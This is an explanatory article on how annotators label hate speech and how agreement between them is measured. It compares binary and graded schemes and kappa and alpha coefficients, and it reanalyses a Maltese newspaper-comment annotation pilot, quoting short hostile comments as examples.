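# Graded versus binary hate speech labels and agreement between annotators

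## Hate speech labels and how agreement between annotators is measured

Hate speech is language that attacks or demeans people because of a group they belong to, such as a religion, a nationality or a sexual orientation. To train and test software that finds it in online text, researchers and companies need posts that people have labelled. These people, known as annotators, often disagree. Most datasets ask them for a binary label, a yes-or-no judgement on whether a text is hate speech. One proposed remedy is a graded scheme, which records more than two degrees or kinds of hostility, for instance by asking who the target is and whether the text insults, threatens or calls for action. It is hard to establish whether annotators agree more under a graded scheme, because the usual measures of agreement also depend on the number of classes, how common hate speech is in the sample and the choice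 of formula.

### Why more than one person labels each text

Researchers need labels from more than one person to check whether the labelling instructions give stable results. Artstein and Poesio (2008) explain why in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of agreement measures. If people working independently label the same texts similarly, they have probably understood the guidelines the same way, and a researcher can expect them to stay consistent. If their labels are inconsistent, either some of the annotators are wrong or the scheme does not suit the material. Consistent labels can still be wrong, however, because two annotators with the same prejudice will make the same mistakes.

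Hate speech annotators often fall short of this standard. HateXplain, a widely used dataset, contains 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that the three were not unanimous on 48.7% of the training posts. Dataset builders usually settle such cases by majority vote, which removes the dissenting label from the training data. When Muhumuza and colleagues trained BERT, a standard language model, on the majority labels, it matched them on about 80% of the test posts where the annotators had been unanimous and on about 58% of the others. Some gap is to be expected, because a label decided by a two-to-one vote is less reliable. But on posts disputed between "hate speech" and "offensive", the model's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 0.71.

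Some of the disagreement seems to come from differences in annotator threshold, the degree of hostility at which a given person starts to label a post as hate speech. Among the disputed test posts, every annotator found 42.6% at least offensive, and the dispute was only over whether they were hate speech. HateXplain's annotators also marked the words they based their labels on. In 73.1% of the pairs who chose different labels on these posts, the marked words overlapped substantially, and some pairs marked exactly the same words. This fits the threshold explanation, but as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge, with only three annotators a two-to-one split could also mean that one of them misread the post.

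Annotators' thresholds also vary with experience. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, cites earlier work in which amateur annotators labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, although both groups had received training. Some texts are also hard to label. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which covers TikTok comments, notes that annotators must distinguish hostility towards a group from criticism of a policy, and that writers may imply bias without stating it.

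Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that dataset builders should replace the distinction between hateful and offensive with a graded scale, for example from 1 to 5. They predict that annotators would then disagree less at the boundary, but they did not test this.

### Three forms of graded scheme

Suppose an annotator has to label this invented comment on a news story: "Refugees are parasites. Throw them all out." A binary label records only whether the annotator considers the comment hate speech.

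On an ordered severity scale, the annotator picks one of several levels, such as 0 for acceptable, 1 for rude, 2 for insulting a group and 3 for calling for action against it. If one annotator gives a comment a 2 and another gives the same comment a 3, the data show that they disagree by only one level.

In a nested scheme, annotators answer a later question only if they gave a certain answer to an earlier one. For example, an annotator might first decide whether a comment is about a group. If it is, they decide whether it is negative, and if it is negative, whether it proposes doing something to the group. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), a study of Twitter, annotators sorted posts into hate, offensive and neutral, then divided the hate posts into violent and non-violent.

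When attributes are separate, the annotator records each feature of a comment independently, for example: target, refugees; insult, yes; call for action, yes; threat of violence, no. The dataset builder can then set a rule for which combinations count as hate speech, producing a derived binary label that no annotator gave directly. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, similarly split the judgement into parts. Their annotators identified derogatory or inciting language and a target group, and a tweet with both counted as hateful. The annotators also answered the yes-or-no question directly, and this answer was consistent with their earlier ones 94.5% of the time. A derived binary label can therefore come close to a direct one, though Rahman and colleagues had explained the definition to their annotators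 step by step before asking.

### Percent agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement. With two annotators, it is the share of items to which both gave the same label. With more than two, researchers calculate the share of annotator pairs who chose the same label for each item, then average these shares over all items. If three annotators split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, so the item scores 0.33.

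When three people label each item, percent agreement has a higher minimum for binary labels than for graded ones. With only two labels to choose from, at least one of the three pairs of annotators must agree, so percent agreement cannot fall below one third. It can fall to zero if there are three or more labels, because each person can choose a different one.

Raw agreement also tends to be higher when there are fewer labels, because annotators agree by chance more often. Two annotators who click at random and use every label equally often will agree on half the items if there are two labels and on a third if there are three. Artstein and Poesio credit the communication researcher William Scott with raising this objection in 1955. They add that chance agreement rises when one label is much more common than the others. For both reasons, researchers usually report a chance-corrected coefficient,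 which subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

### Cohen's, Fleiss' and Randolph's kappa

The best-known coefficients share one formula:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed percent agreement, written as a proportion, and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement below chance. The versions of kappa differ in how they calculate Pe.

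Jacob Cohen's kappa, from 1960, is for two annotators. It calculates the agreement expected by chance, Pe, from how often each annotator uses each label. If one annotator says yes to 40% of the texts and the other to 10%, the probability that both say yes by chance is 0.4 × 0.1, and the probability that both say no is 0.6 × 0.9. Pe is the sum of the two, 0.58.

Joseph Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, works for any number of annotators. It pools all their labels and calculates the agreement expected by chance as Pe = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ², where k is the number of classes and pᵢ is the share of labels in class i. Artstein and Poesio point out that, despite its name, it extends an older coefficient, Scott's pi, rather than Cohen's kappa.

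Justus Randolph's 2005 kappa sets Pe = 1/k regardless of how often annotators used each class. It extends the coefficient S, which Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein proposed in 1954, to many annotators.

Suppose two annotators read the same 100 comments and rank them identically from mildest to most hostile, but their thresholds differ. One labels the 40 most hostile comments as hate speech, and the other labels only the 10 most hostile. They agree on 10 positives and 60 negatives, so their observed agreement (Po) is 0.70.

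| Coefficient | Pe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.04 + 0.54 = 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625 | 0.20 |
| Randolph's kappa | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.40 |

Cohen's value is higher than Fleiss' because Cohen's formula treats part of the gap between the two annotators' thresholds as chance. Methodologists have argued for decades over whether this is a fault. Artstein and Poesio argue that the choice depends on the question being asked, since Fleiss' version estimates chance agreement for arbitrary annotators, while Cohen's estimates it for the particular people who did the work. The choice matters in practice for hate speech because different thresholds are suspected to be one of the main causes of disagreement.

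That Fleiss' value came out below Randolph's is no accident of the example. On the same data it can never be higher. The squared differences between each class share and 1/k cannot add up to less than zero:

(p₁ − 1/k)² + … + (pₖ − 1/k)² ≥ 0

The shares sum to 1, so multiplying out the brackets leaves p₁² + … + pₖ² ≥ 1/k. Fleiss' Pe is therefore at least as large as Randolph's. Po is the same for both, and kappa can be written as 1 − (1 − Po)/(1 − Pe), which falls as Pe rises. The two kappas are equal only when annotators use all the classes equally often or agree perfectly. A study that reports Randolph's kappa will therefore tend to appear to have higher agreement than one that reports Fleiss', and the difference grows as the labels become more unevenly distributed.

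Another weakness of Randolph's kappa, which matters for graded schemes, is that unused labels can raise it. If the form in the example had offered two more labels that neither annotator picked, Randolph's kappa would have risen from 0.40 to 0.60, because 1/k would have dropped from a half to a quarter. Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa would not have changed. Scott made this objection to S in 1955.

### Disagreements of different sizes

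All three kappas weight every disagreement equally. On a severity scale, this seems to discard useful information, since confusing "insulting" with "calling for action" is less serious than confusing "acceptable" with "calling for action". A weighted or ordinal coefficient takes these distances into account.

The most flexible measure is Krippendorff's alpha, named after the content analyst Klaus Krippendorff:

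α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement, averaged over pairs of labels given to the same item. De is the disagreement expected if the same pool of labels were scattered over the items at random. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. The researcher supplies a distance between every two classes. With the nominal distance, two identical labels are 0 apart and any two different labels are 1 apart. Alpha then almost equals Fleiss' kappa, apart from a small correction for sample size. (A recent overview, James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, equates nominal alpha for two annotators with Cohen's kappa. The algebra in Artstein and Poesio leads to Scott's pi instead.)

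The ordinal distance between two levels depends on how many labels lie between them. It equals the number of labels at the two levels and any levels between them, minus half of the labels at the two levels themselves, all squared. If 100 labels on a four-level scale include 60 "acceptable", 20 "rude", 15 "insulting" and 5 "calling for action", the distance between "acceptable" and "rude" is (80 − 40)² = 1,600, and the distance between "insulting" and "calling for action" is (20 − 10)² = 100. Both pairs are neighbours on the scale, yet a confusion within the first pair counts sixteen times as much as one within the second. Few readers of an ordinal alpha will have this weighting in mind. In hate speech data, most labels are usually at the lower end of the scale, so confusions there usually count more.

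Weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1968, has the same form, one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but it is for two annotators. Like Cohen's original kappa, it calculates expected disagreement from how often each annotator uses each label. The researcher sets the weights. Linear weights are proportional to the number of levels between two labels, and quadratic weights are proportional to the square of that number, so disagreements between distant labels dominate.

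Weighting can raise the coefficient only slightly, because it lowers expected disagreement as well as observed disagreement. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two annotators sort 100 utterances into three classes and disagree on 12, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.801. If six of those disagreements count only half, because one of the classes lies between the other two, observed disagreement falls from 0.12 to 0.09 and expected disagreement from 0.604 to 0.49. The weighted kappa is 0.816. The coefficient goes up only if disagreements between neighbouring classes make up a larger share of the observed disagreements than they would by chance.

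Nested labeling schemes fit neither kind of distance well, because an annotator who stops at the first question doesn't answer the others. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories* (2023) extends Fleiss' kappa to such data. Its method gives 0.692 on one worked example, while two existing methods give 0.602 and 0.379 on the same labels.

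### The prevalence effect

Hate speech is rare in most samples, which strongly affects the agreement coefficients. Prevalence here means the share of all labels that are positive. In each row of the table below, two annotators label 100 texts and agree on 90 of them. Both use the positive label equally often, so Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa are equal.

| Prevalence | Both yes | One yes, one no | Both no | Pe | Cohen's or Fleiss' kappa | Randolph's kappa |
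|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 10 | 45 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 5 | 10 | 85 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0 | 10 | 90 | 0.905 | −0.05 | 0.80 |

The annotators agree on nine texts in ten throughout, but kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.44 and then below zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a comparison of language models as safety raters, treats this partly as a flaw in the formula. It reports percent agreement alongside alpha and kappa because skewed labels can deflate the coefficients even when raters mostly agree.

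The columns of counts show that at 50% prevalence, at least one annotator said yes to 55 texts, and both said yes to 45 of them. At 10% prevalence, the figures are 15 and 5. If the purpose of the dataset is to find hate speech, the annotators really are doing worse in the second case, and the high percent agreement comes from texts that nobody would have called hateful. The low kappa is therefore informative, but it cannot show whether one group of annotators is more careful than another whose sample contained more hate speech.

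The same effect occurs when nearly every label is positive. *AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image generators would produce hateful pictures with animals or toy figures in place of people. At least two annotators gave each of the 13,124 pictures a binary label. The initial two agreed on 96.0% of the pictures, but nominal alpha was only 0.562 because, according to the published counts, about 95% of the initial labels were "hateful". The two annotators agreed that only 364 pictures were not hateful, and they disagreed on 521.

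Calculating alpha from the same counts for each part of the dataset ranks the two parts in the opposite order from percentage agreement. For pictures made from a text prompt, the annotators agreed 98.2% of the time, but alpha is about 0.06 because they jointly rejected only five of 7,956 pictures. For pictures made by editing or in conversation, agreement was lower, at 92.6%, but alpha is about 0.61.

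Rahman and colleagues' data had few positives, as is more usual. Three annotators labelled each tweet, with 72% agreement and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.16. The paper also reports a value of 0.58 for AC1, Kilem Gwet's coefficient, which is meant to be steadier when classes are imbalanced. For two classes, AC1 sets chance agreement, Pe, at 2p(1 − p), where p is the prevalence. This term shrinks as one class becomes more common, while the chance term in Fleiss' kappa grows. The different chance terms account for the entire gap between 0.16 and 0.58. Rahman and colleagues conclude that kappa values are not comparable across studies.

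### Reading the values

Many papers describe a coefficient in words, using bands that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. A value below 0 is "poor", 0 to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Researchers who follow Krippendorff's stricter minimum values rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.800, and discard anything lower.

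The Landis and Koch bands and Krippendorff's minimum alpha are both conventions. Landis and Koch gave no evidence for their bands, and the minimum alpha ought to depend on how serious a wrong conclusion would be. The two can lead to quite different judgements of the same data. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Fleiss' kappa for hate, offensive and neutral was 0.50, which is "moderate" on the bands but too low to use if one applies Krippendorff's minimum. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) likewise describes HateXplain's agreement of 0.46 as moderate, but it calls a value of 0.27 for an emotion dataset low, which the bands would call "fair". Even the choice between Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa can determine whether the same labels fall above or below 0.67, so James has good reason to recommend reporting confidence intervals and describing the labelling set-up instead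 of giving only a number and an adjective.

None of these conventions accounts for the number of classes, which is the central difficulty in comparing graded with binary labels. Annotators with four levels have more ways to disagree than annotators with two, so percent agreement tends to be lower. Chance agreement is usually lower as well, which raises the coefficient. If annotators use all the classes equally often, 60% agreement gives a kappa of 0.20 with two classes and 0.47 with four. The net effect depends on the data. Suppose a graded scheme has a kappa of 0.45 and a binary label has 0.50. We cannot tell from these values alone which reflects more consistent judgements. A weighted coefficient does not help, because it discounts near misses and binary labels have none.

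Researchers can give graded and binary labels the same number of classes by collapsing the graded labels, usually into two. They either merge the levels on each side of a cut point, where "not hate speech" ends and "hate speech" begins, or apply a rule to the answers. Percent agreement cannot fall when levels merge, because labels that matched before still match. *A family of multi-rater kappas that can always be increased and decreased* (Warrens, 2012) shows that kappa can rise or fall. The cut point also determines the prevalence of the collapsed labels, and therefore the chance agreement that kappa subtracts.

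## The Maltese newspaper comments scheme: attitude, target, suggestion and threat

Researchers at the University of Malta designed a graded scheme, described in *Annotating for Hate Speech* (Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues, 2020). They ask annotators about a comment's attitude, its target and how it expresses that attitude, but never whether it is hate speech. They determine that afterwards by applying a rule to the answers, so the rule sets the cut point. They wrote the scheme for the MaNeCo corpus, which contains more than 2.5 million reader comments that the *Times of Malta* received between 2008 and 2017, including about 380,000 that the newspaper's moderators had deleted.

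### Why the questions leave out "hate speech"

The idea came from earlier work on a smaller set of Maltese comments, 1,130 on migration and 1,109 on LGBTIQ+ matters. The researchers sorted these into positive and negative, then read the negative ones closely to see how they conveyed hostility. They found that the negative category also included comments that didn't attack a minority, such as insults between commenters and one commenter's criticism of Maltese employers for hiring migrants illegally.

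The comments that attacked minorities varied widely in severity. One proposed having Muslim migrants executed. Another said that Malta was too small to go on receiving "these people". The second comment contains no open insult, but Assimakopoulos and colleagues consider it discriminatory too, because "these people" separates migrants from an "us" who deserve the country's resources. Other commenters used metaphor, allusion or exaggeration, for example asking whether Malta would become "the New Caliphate".

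An annotator who gives such a comment a binary label has to decide both what it conveys and how hostile it must be to count as hate speech. Annotators' thresholds differ partly because the law mostly concerns incitement, while in everyday use the term also covers insults and abuse. Assimakopoulos and colleagues conclude that researchers should, as far as possible, avoid questions whose answers depend on the annotator's own idea of hate speech or views about the minority.

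Assimakopoulos and colleagues left out intensity and aggressiveness for the same reason. An earlier Italian corpus had recorded both, with intensity graded from 0 to 4. They thought that people with different backgrounds would grade the same text very differently, which would reduce agreement. This is plausible, but they did not test it, since their pilot compared the scheme only with a binary label.

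### Cortese's four points

The scheme places comments on a four-point scale from the sociologist Anthony Cortese:

1. **Unintentional discrimination:** offending a minority without meaning to, for example by using an outdated word such as "coloured".
2. **Conscious discrimination:** insulting a minority deliberately, for example by describing migrants as "invaders".
3. **Incitement to discriminatory hatred:** encouraging society to hate and exclude a minority, for example by suggesting that migrants bring contagious diseases.
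4. **Incitement to discriminatory violence:** encouraging violence against a minority, for example by suggesting that its members be executed.

According to Assimakopoulos and colleagues, most hate speech laws appear to cover only the third and fourth points, but many annotators would also call the first two hate speech.

### The questions in order

The scheme is nested, so annotators answer the later questions only if they judge the comment to be negative.

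1. Is the attitude of the comment positive, negative or neutral?
2. If it is negative, is the target an individual or a group? If it is an individual, is the reason that person's membership of a group? The annotator then names the group.
3. How does the comment express the attitude? The annotator ticks all that apply of seven strategies: derogatory term, generalisation, insult, sarcasm, stereotyping, suggestion and threat. If there is a suggestion, does it call for violence against the group?

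Annotators do not have to know which groups the law protects, because researchers can work this out from the name of the group. They would keep a comment about migrants, for example, and set aside one about politicians. The seven strategies come from a European project that studied comments in nine countries. Assimakopoulos and colleagues considered letting annotators add their own strategies, but decided that the answers would be too hard to group.

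The answers translate into Cortese's points as follows.

| Strategies in a negative comment about a minority | Cortese's scale | Derived binary label |
|---|---|---|
| Only derogatory terms, generalisation, insult, sarcasm or stereotyping | Points 1 and 2 | Not hate speech |
| A suggestion that does not call for violence | Point 3 | Hate speech |
| A threat, or a suggestion that calls for violence | Point 4 | Hate speech |

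A comment therefore counts as hate speech if it is negative, targets a minority or one of its members, and contains a suggestion or a threat. Five of the seven strategies do not affect this derived binary label, and neither does the question about violence, which only separates point 3 from point 4. Two annotators could disagree about all of these and still produce the same label.

Points 1 and 2 differ in intention, but none of the questions covers it. Assimakopoulos and colleagues suggest using agreement as a rough guide. Unintentional discrimination tends to go unnoticed, so if most annotators notice the discrimination in a comment, it was probably conscious. On this reading, some disagreement comes from the comment itself rather than from faulty labelling.

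### Four comments taken through the scheme

A single answer can change how the comment about Malta's size is classified. An annotator who thinks the comment is only about space may choose "neutral" and stop there, so it is not classed as hate speech. An annotator who chooses "negative" will name migrants as the target but may struggle to find a strategy that fits. If they think the commenter is proposing that Malta stop admitting migrants, they will tick "suggestion", and the comment is classed as hate speech at point 3. If they see only a complaint, it stays below the cut point. Assimakopoulos and colleagues place this comment at the mild end of the continuum.

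Another commenter wants schools to teach children to respect everyone, but calls teaching gender diversity "too complicated and abnormal" for them. The attitude is at least partly negative, and the target is transgender people. The comment also reaches point 3, because advice on what schools should teach is a suggestion.

The opposite happens with a comment that accuses gay people of "lacking a sense of decency" and cites the costumes at gay parades as proof. It is negative, targets a minority, and contains an insult and a generalisation. But it contains no suggestion or threat, so the derived binary label is "not hate speech". Assimakopoulos and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that remarks like this belong in a hate speech corpus, but their rule excludes them.

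The fourth comment is ambiguous. It appeared under an article about a Nigerian rape victim in Malta who was fighting to bring one of her two children there. The commenter asked the authorities to simplify the process and "allow this woman to unite with her daughter in Nigeria". This could be a clumsy plea to let the daughter come to Malta, in which case the attitude is positive and the remaining questions do not apply. It could also mean that Malta should deport the mother. An annotator who reads it that way will probably choose "negative", say that the woman is targeted as a migrant, and tick "suggestion", which makes the comment hate speech. Two careful annotators can reach opposite labels. The scheme cannot prevent this, but their answers would show that they disagreed about the commenter's attitude, which two conflicting binary labels would not show.

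### How much judgement the questions still require

Assimakopoulos and colleagues admit that the question about attitude is partly subjective, but argue that annotators have to judge only what the commenter feels, not whether the comment is hateful. A negative attitude is also ordinary, since people express one whenever they disagree. This probably makes the question easier. However, annotators can still differ over how critical a comment must be to count as negative, and in a nested scheme their answer to an early question determines whether they see the later ones.

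Ruiter, Reiners and colleagues (2022), in *Placing M-Phasis on the Plurality of Hate*, avoid this dependence. Their corpus contains about 9,000 French and German comments on news about migration. They record 23 features and, like the Maltese team, do not ask whether a comment is hateful. Their questions about negative evaluations and recommended actions are independent of each other. One of their examples reads, in translation, "No more migrants. We have enough worries of our own." They label it as containing no negative evaluation but recommending negative, non-violent treatment of migrants. In the Maltese scheme, an annotator who found the attitude neutral would not record that recommendation, while one who found it negative would place the comment at point 3.

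Ruiter and colleagues report kappas between 0.77 and 1 for their features, from 100 comments in each language with two annotators per comment. Because they treated every possible answer as a separate yes-or-no decision, their kappa, like Randolph's, sets chance agreement at one half. A value of 0.77 therefore means 88.5% raw agreement, which is easier to reach when most answers rarely apply and both annotators can leave them blank. They also had no binary label for comparison, so the result does not show that separate features improve agreement.

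The word "suggestion" is also ambiguous. It can mean a proposal, such as sending migrants home, or an insinuation, such as that migrants carry diseases. Cortese's scale puts the claim about diseases at point 3. If annotators take "suggestion" to mean a proposal, they will probably tick "stereotyping" or "generalisation" for that claim instead, and the comment will fall to point 1 or 2. The derived binary label therefore depends on how annotators understand the word.

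Even if annotators apply the categories consistently, the ranking may not match how severe people find the comments. One Maltese commenter wrote that the country was importing "a discredited, disheveled and destructive culture". This is an insult without a proposal, so it ranks below a polite request to admit fewer migrants. Many readers would probably find the insult more severe.

Assimakopoulos and colleagues justify the order on the grounds that incitement is usually illegal, while insults alone usually are not. But Maltese law is less clear-cut. *Xenophobic Hate Speech in Malta* (Vella Muskat, 2024) quotes the relevant article of the Criminal Code, which covers "threatening, abusive or insulting words" if the speaker intends to stir up violence or racial hatred, or if either is likely to result. An insult could meet that definition without containing any suggestion.

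A rule does have the advantage that researchers can change it. If they want a broader definition of hate speech, they can include insults and derive the labels again from the same answers, whereas with a binary label they would have to ask the annotators again.

### Later versions of the scheme

In the 2020 pilot, annotators who used the scheme agreed more often than those who gave a binary label. Vella Muskat, one of the scheme's designers, later tested it in a doctoral thesis on MaNeCo comments about migration. In the thesis's revised questionnaire, annotators now answered yes or no to whether a comment was negative, and chose from five strategies instead of seven, because generalisation was merged with stereotyping and derogatory terms with insults. They also recorded whether a comment was negative only because it agreed or disagreed with an earlier one. A glossary explained each term,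 and its examples of suggestions were proposals for action.

Six annotators worked in two groups of three. The first group used the scheme and then gave binary labels, and the second group did the reverse. At each stage both groups labelled the same comments. The table shows Fleiss' kappa for the derived and direct binary labels.

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme, derived binary label | 0.406 (group 1) | 0.200 (group 2) |
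| Direct binary label | 0.347 (group 2) | 0.113 (group 1) |

The scheme's kappa was higher at both stages, but only by 0.06 and 0.09. Agreement fell by more than that between the stages, by 0.29 in the first group and 0.15 in the second. Vella Muskat suggests that fatigue may have contributed. The work was distressing, and one member of the second group stopped for a long period before finishing. With only three people in each group, differences between the annotators could also explain the scheme's small lead.

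The instructions make the comparison harder to interpret. The guidelines for the binary label gave two examples of hate speech, both about killing people, and explained each by its "direct reference to violence". One example of a comment that was not hate speech complained that a failed asylum seeker had not been deported. Annotators may well have concluded that hate speech requires violence. The scheme's rule, however, counted any negative comment that proposed sending migrants home as hate speech. The binary label may therefore have had a higher threshold and fewer positives, which tends to lower kappa.

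Before deriving the labels, Vella Muskat also removed comments that annotators had marked as not negative, or as negative about groups other than migrants. If the kappas for the scheme exclude these comments, they cover a narrower set than the kappas for the binary label.

The thesis also gives kappas for discrimination, meaning negative comments about migrants without a suggestion, threat or call for violence. These were 0.416 and 0.430, higher than either group's value for hate speech under the scheme. Vella Muskat concludes that annotators find hostility easier to identify than hate speech, possibly because suggestions and threats are hard to recognise. If so, the question about attitude, which worried the designers, may be less of a problem than the question about suggestions and threats, which decides the label.

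Vella Muskat's final hate speech collection contains the 116 comments that at least two of the three annotators in the first group labelled as hate speech under the scheme. These comments contain more than 100 suggestions, over half of them to send migrants back, and very few direct calls for violence. One commenter objected to treating migrants as children before their age was confirmed, and wanted officials to "check first, verify". Under the rule, this comment counts as hate speech but the insult about a "destructive culture" would not, even though the glossary uses it as a model example of an insult.

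Baider and Gregoriou (2024), in *Annotating linguistic features of extreme narratives*, brought back the kind of grading the Maltese team had avoided. They found the positive, neutral and negative labels in their own earlier work too coarse and replaced them with a scale from +1 to −3, where −1 is negative but polite, −2 is insulting or aggressive, and −3 is open incitement or an attempt to attack or demean the target. The scale still mostly treats insults as less severe than incitement, but it now also treats polite objections as less severe than insults.

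Baider and Gregoriou's pilot, on 250 Greek and English comments, also suggests that calls for violence are not always easy to identify. One comment attributed to Muslims the belief that men who have sex with men must be put to death. One annotator considered this an indirect call for killing, while another found no direct call for harm. Baider and Gregoriou planned to clarify their definitions of threat and incitement to violence before the next round.

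## The Maltese pilot: 24 annotators, 15 comments and a derived binary label

Before using their scheme on the MaNeCo corpus, Assimakopoulos and colleagues compared it with a binary label in a small pilot. Annotators who used the scheme agreed 84.6% of the time, against 76.8% for those who gave a binary label. They report a rise in Fleiss' kappa from 0.54 to 0.69, but two rows of their table appear to be swapped, and the real rise was probably from 0.48 to 0.58. Some of the gain seems to come from the rule for collapsing the scheme's answers into a binary label, which produced fewer positive labels than annotators gave when asked the yes-or-no question directly.

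### Two groups and fifteen comments

The 24 annotators were mostly academics and students, aged 21 to 60. Assimakopoulos and colleagues split them into two groups of 12 with a similar mix of ages and genders. The binary group labelled each comment as hate speech or not, using the definition in the Maltese Criminal Code. The graded group answered the scheme's questions about attitude, target and strategy. Everyone worked alone, and both groups read the same 15 comments in random order.

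The comments came from the team's earlier Maltese collection, which they had already analysed closely. They picked three comments of each of five types:

- incitement to violence against migrants
- discrimination against migrants without incitement
- negative comments that do not target migrants
- positive comments about migrants
- ambiguous comments

The ambiguous type covers comments that readers can take in two ways, like the one about the Nigerian mother, and comments that express more than one attitude. For example, one commenter accepts that marriage is a choice between people in love, then adds that swans mate for life as "male and female, not male and male".

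Annotators in the graded group did not have to say whether a comment was hate speech. Assimakopoulos and colleagues derived the binary label afterwards with their rule, under which a negative comment about a minority counts as hate speech only if it contains a suggestion or a threat. They admit that collapsing the answers into two classes may seem odd after they had argued against binary labels, but they needed the same number of classes in both groups to compare agreement fairly. They also do not object to binary classification itself, though they think a reliable one has to be based on smaller decisions about attitude, target and strategy.

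The practical reason for collapsing the grades is sound, since coefficients for different numbers of classes are hard to compare. But collapsing does not give the two groups the same share of positive labels, which also affects agreement. The other reason limits the pilot to testing one way of producing binary labels, so it does not show whether annotators agree on the grades themselves.

### Two rows that appear to have changed places

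The paper prints these results:

| | Binary group | Graded group (derived binary label) |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 76.8% | 84.6% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.48 | 0.58 |

Assimakopoulos and colleagues emphasise Fleiss' kappa, which on the Landis and Koch bands would have risen from "moderate" to "substantial".

The percent agreement makes it possible to check the other rows. With two classes, Randolph's kappa is simply 2Po − 1, as Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, note in their guide to agreement on yes-or-no medical judgements. For the two groups this gives:

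2 × 0.768 − 1 = 0.536

2 × 0.846 − 1 = 0.692

These round to 0.54 and 0.69, the values that the paper prints for Fleiss' kappa.

The printed values for Randolph's kappa, 0.48 and 0.58, cannot be correct. With 76.8% agreement, this coefficient must be at least 0.54, and extra classes would only raise it. Both values are possible for Fleiss' kappa, which can never exceed Randolph's on the same data. The printed Fleiss values would be possible only if both groups had said yes and no about equally often, and then the two rows should have matched. Swapping the Fleiss and Randolph row labels accounts for all four numbers.

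On this reading, Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.58, and both values are "moderate". In terms of disagreement, which Vanbelle and colleagues find easier to grasp, the binary group disagreed 52% as often as chance would predict, and the graded group 42% as often. The correction also matters under Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667, because 0.69 would pass and 0.58 does not.

Randolph's kappa does rise from "moderate" to "substantial" once the rows are swapped. Assimakopoulos and colleagues included it because they consider it more suitable when annotators do not know in advance how often each class should occur. With two classes, though, it is only percent agreement on another scale, so it is not separate evidence of a gain.

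The corrected lead of 0.10 is close to the leads of 0.06 and 0.09 that Vella Muskat found in the later test on MaNeCo comments. All three comparisons modestly favour the scheme, and the leads are closer together than they would be with the printed figure of 0.15. The comparisons also share the same collapsing rule, so any advantage from that rule would appear in all of them.

### Fewer positive labels in the graded group

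The paper does not report how often each group's labels came out as "hate speech", but the corrected figures allow a calculation. With two classes and a prevalence of p, Fleiss' kappa expects disagreement of 2p(1 − p) by chance. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives:

2p(1 − p) = (1 − Po) / (1 − κ)

The right-hand side is 0.232 / 0.52 = 0.446 for the binary group and 0.154 / 0.42 = 0.367 for the graded group. Each equation has two solutions, because kappa is the same whichever class counts as positive. Prevalence was therefore 34% or 66% in the binary group and 24% or 76% in the graded group.

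The lower values are much more plausible, because six of the 15 comments either praised migrants or did not target them. If 76% of the graded group's labels had been positive, at least 28 of the positive labels would have been for these six comments, even if all the labels for the other nine were positive.

If every annotator labelled every comment, each group produced 180 labels, and the only whole numbers of positive labels that fit the corrected table are 60 in the binary group and 44 in the graded group. These counts also give each group's agreement on each class separately. Vanbelle and colleagues recommend measuring agreement by class when one class is rare, because agreement on the common class then dominates the overall percentage. Positive agreement is the probability that, if one annotator's label for a comment is "hate speech", another annotator's label is too. Negative agreement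 is the equivalent for "not hate speech".

| Recalculated from the published figures | Binary group | Graded group |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Positive labels out of 180 | 60 | 44 |
| Positive agreement | 65% | 69% |
| Negative agreement | 83% | 90% |

Positive agreement rose by only about three percentage points and negative agreement by about seven, so the scheme mainly improved agreement on comments that people did not consider hateful. For building a collection of hate speech, the improvement is smaller than it appears from the headline figures.

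The fall in prevalence would have raised percent agreement even without any improvement in kappa. If kappa had stayed at 0.48 while prevalence fell to 24%, percent agreement would have been:

1 − 0.52 × 0.367 = 0.81

This is about four points higher than in the binary group, or roughly half of the total 7.8-point gain. The share depends on the order of the calculation. If kappa rises to 0.58 first and prevalence falls afterwards, the drop in prevalence accounts for 3.3 points, a little over two fifths.

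Kappa can change with prevalence, so holding it constant is only a convenient assumption. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* cites work showing that this dependence is strong, and warns against simple cut-offs for this reason. A rarer positive class often lowers kappa, but here kappa rose. This favours the scheme, unless the comments that dropped out of the positive class were the ones annotators disagreed about most.

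### A gap in the sample at the cut point

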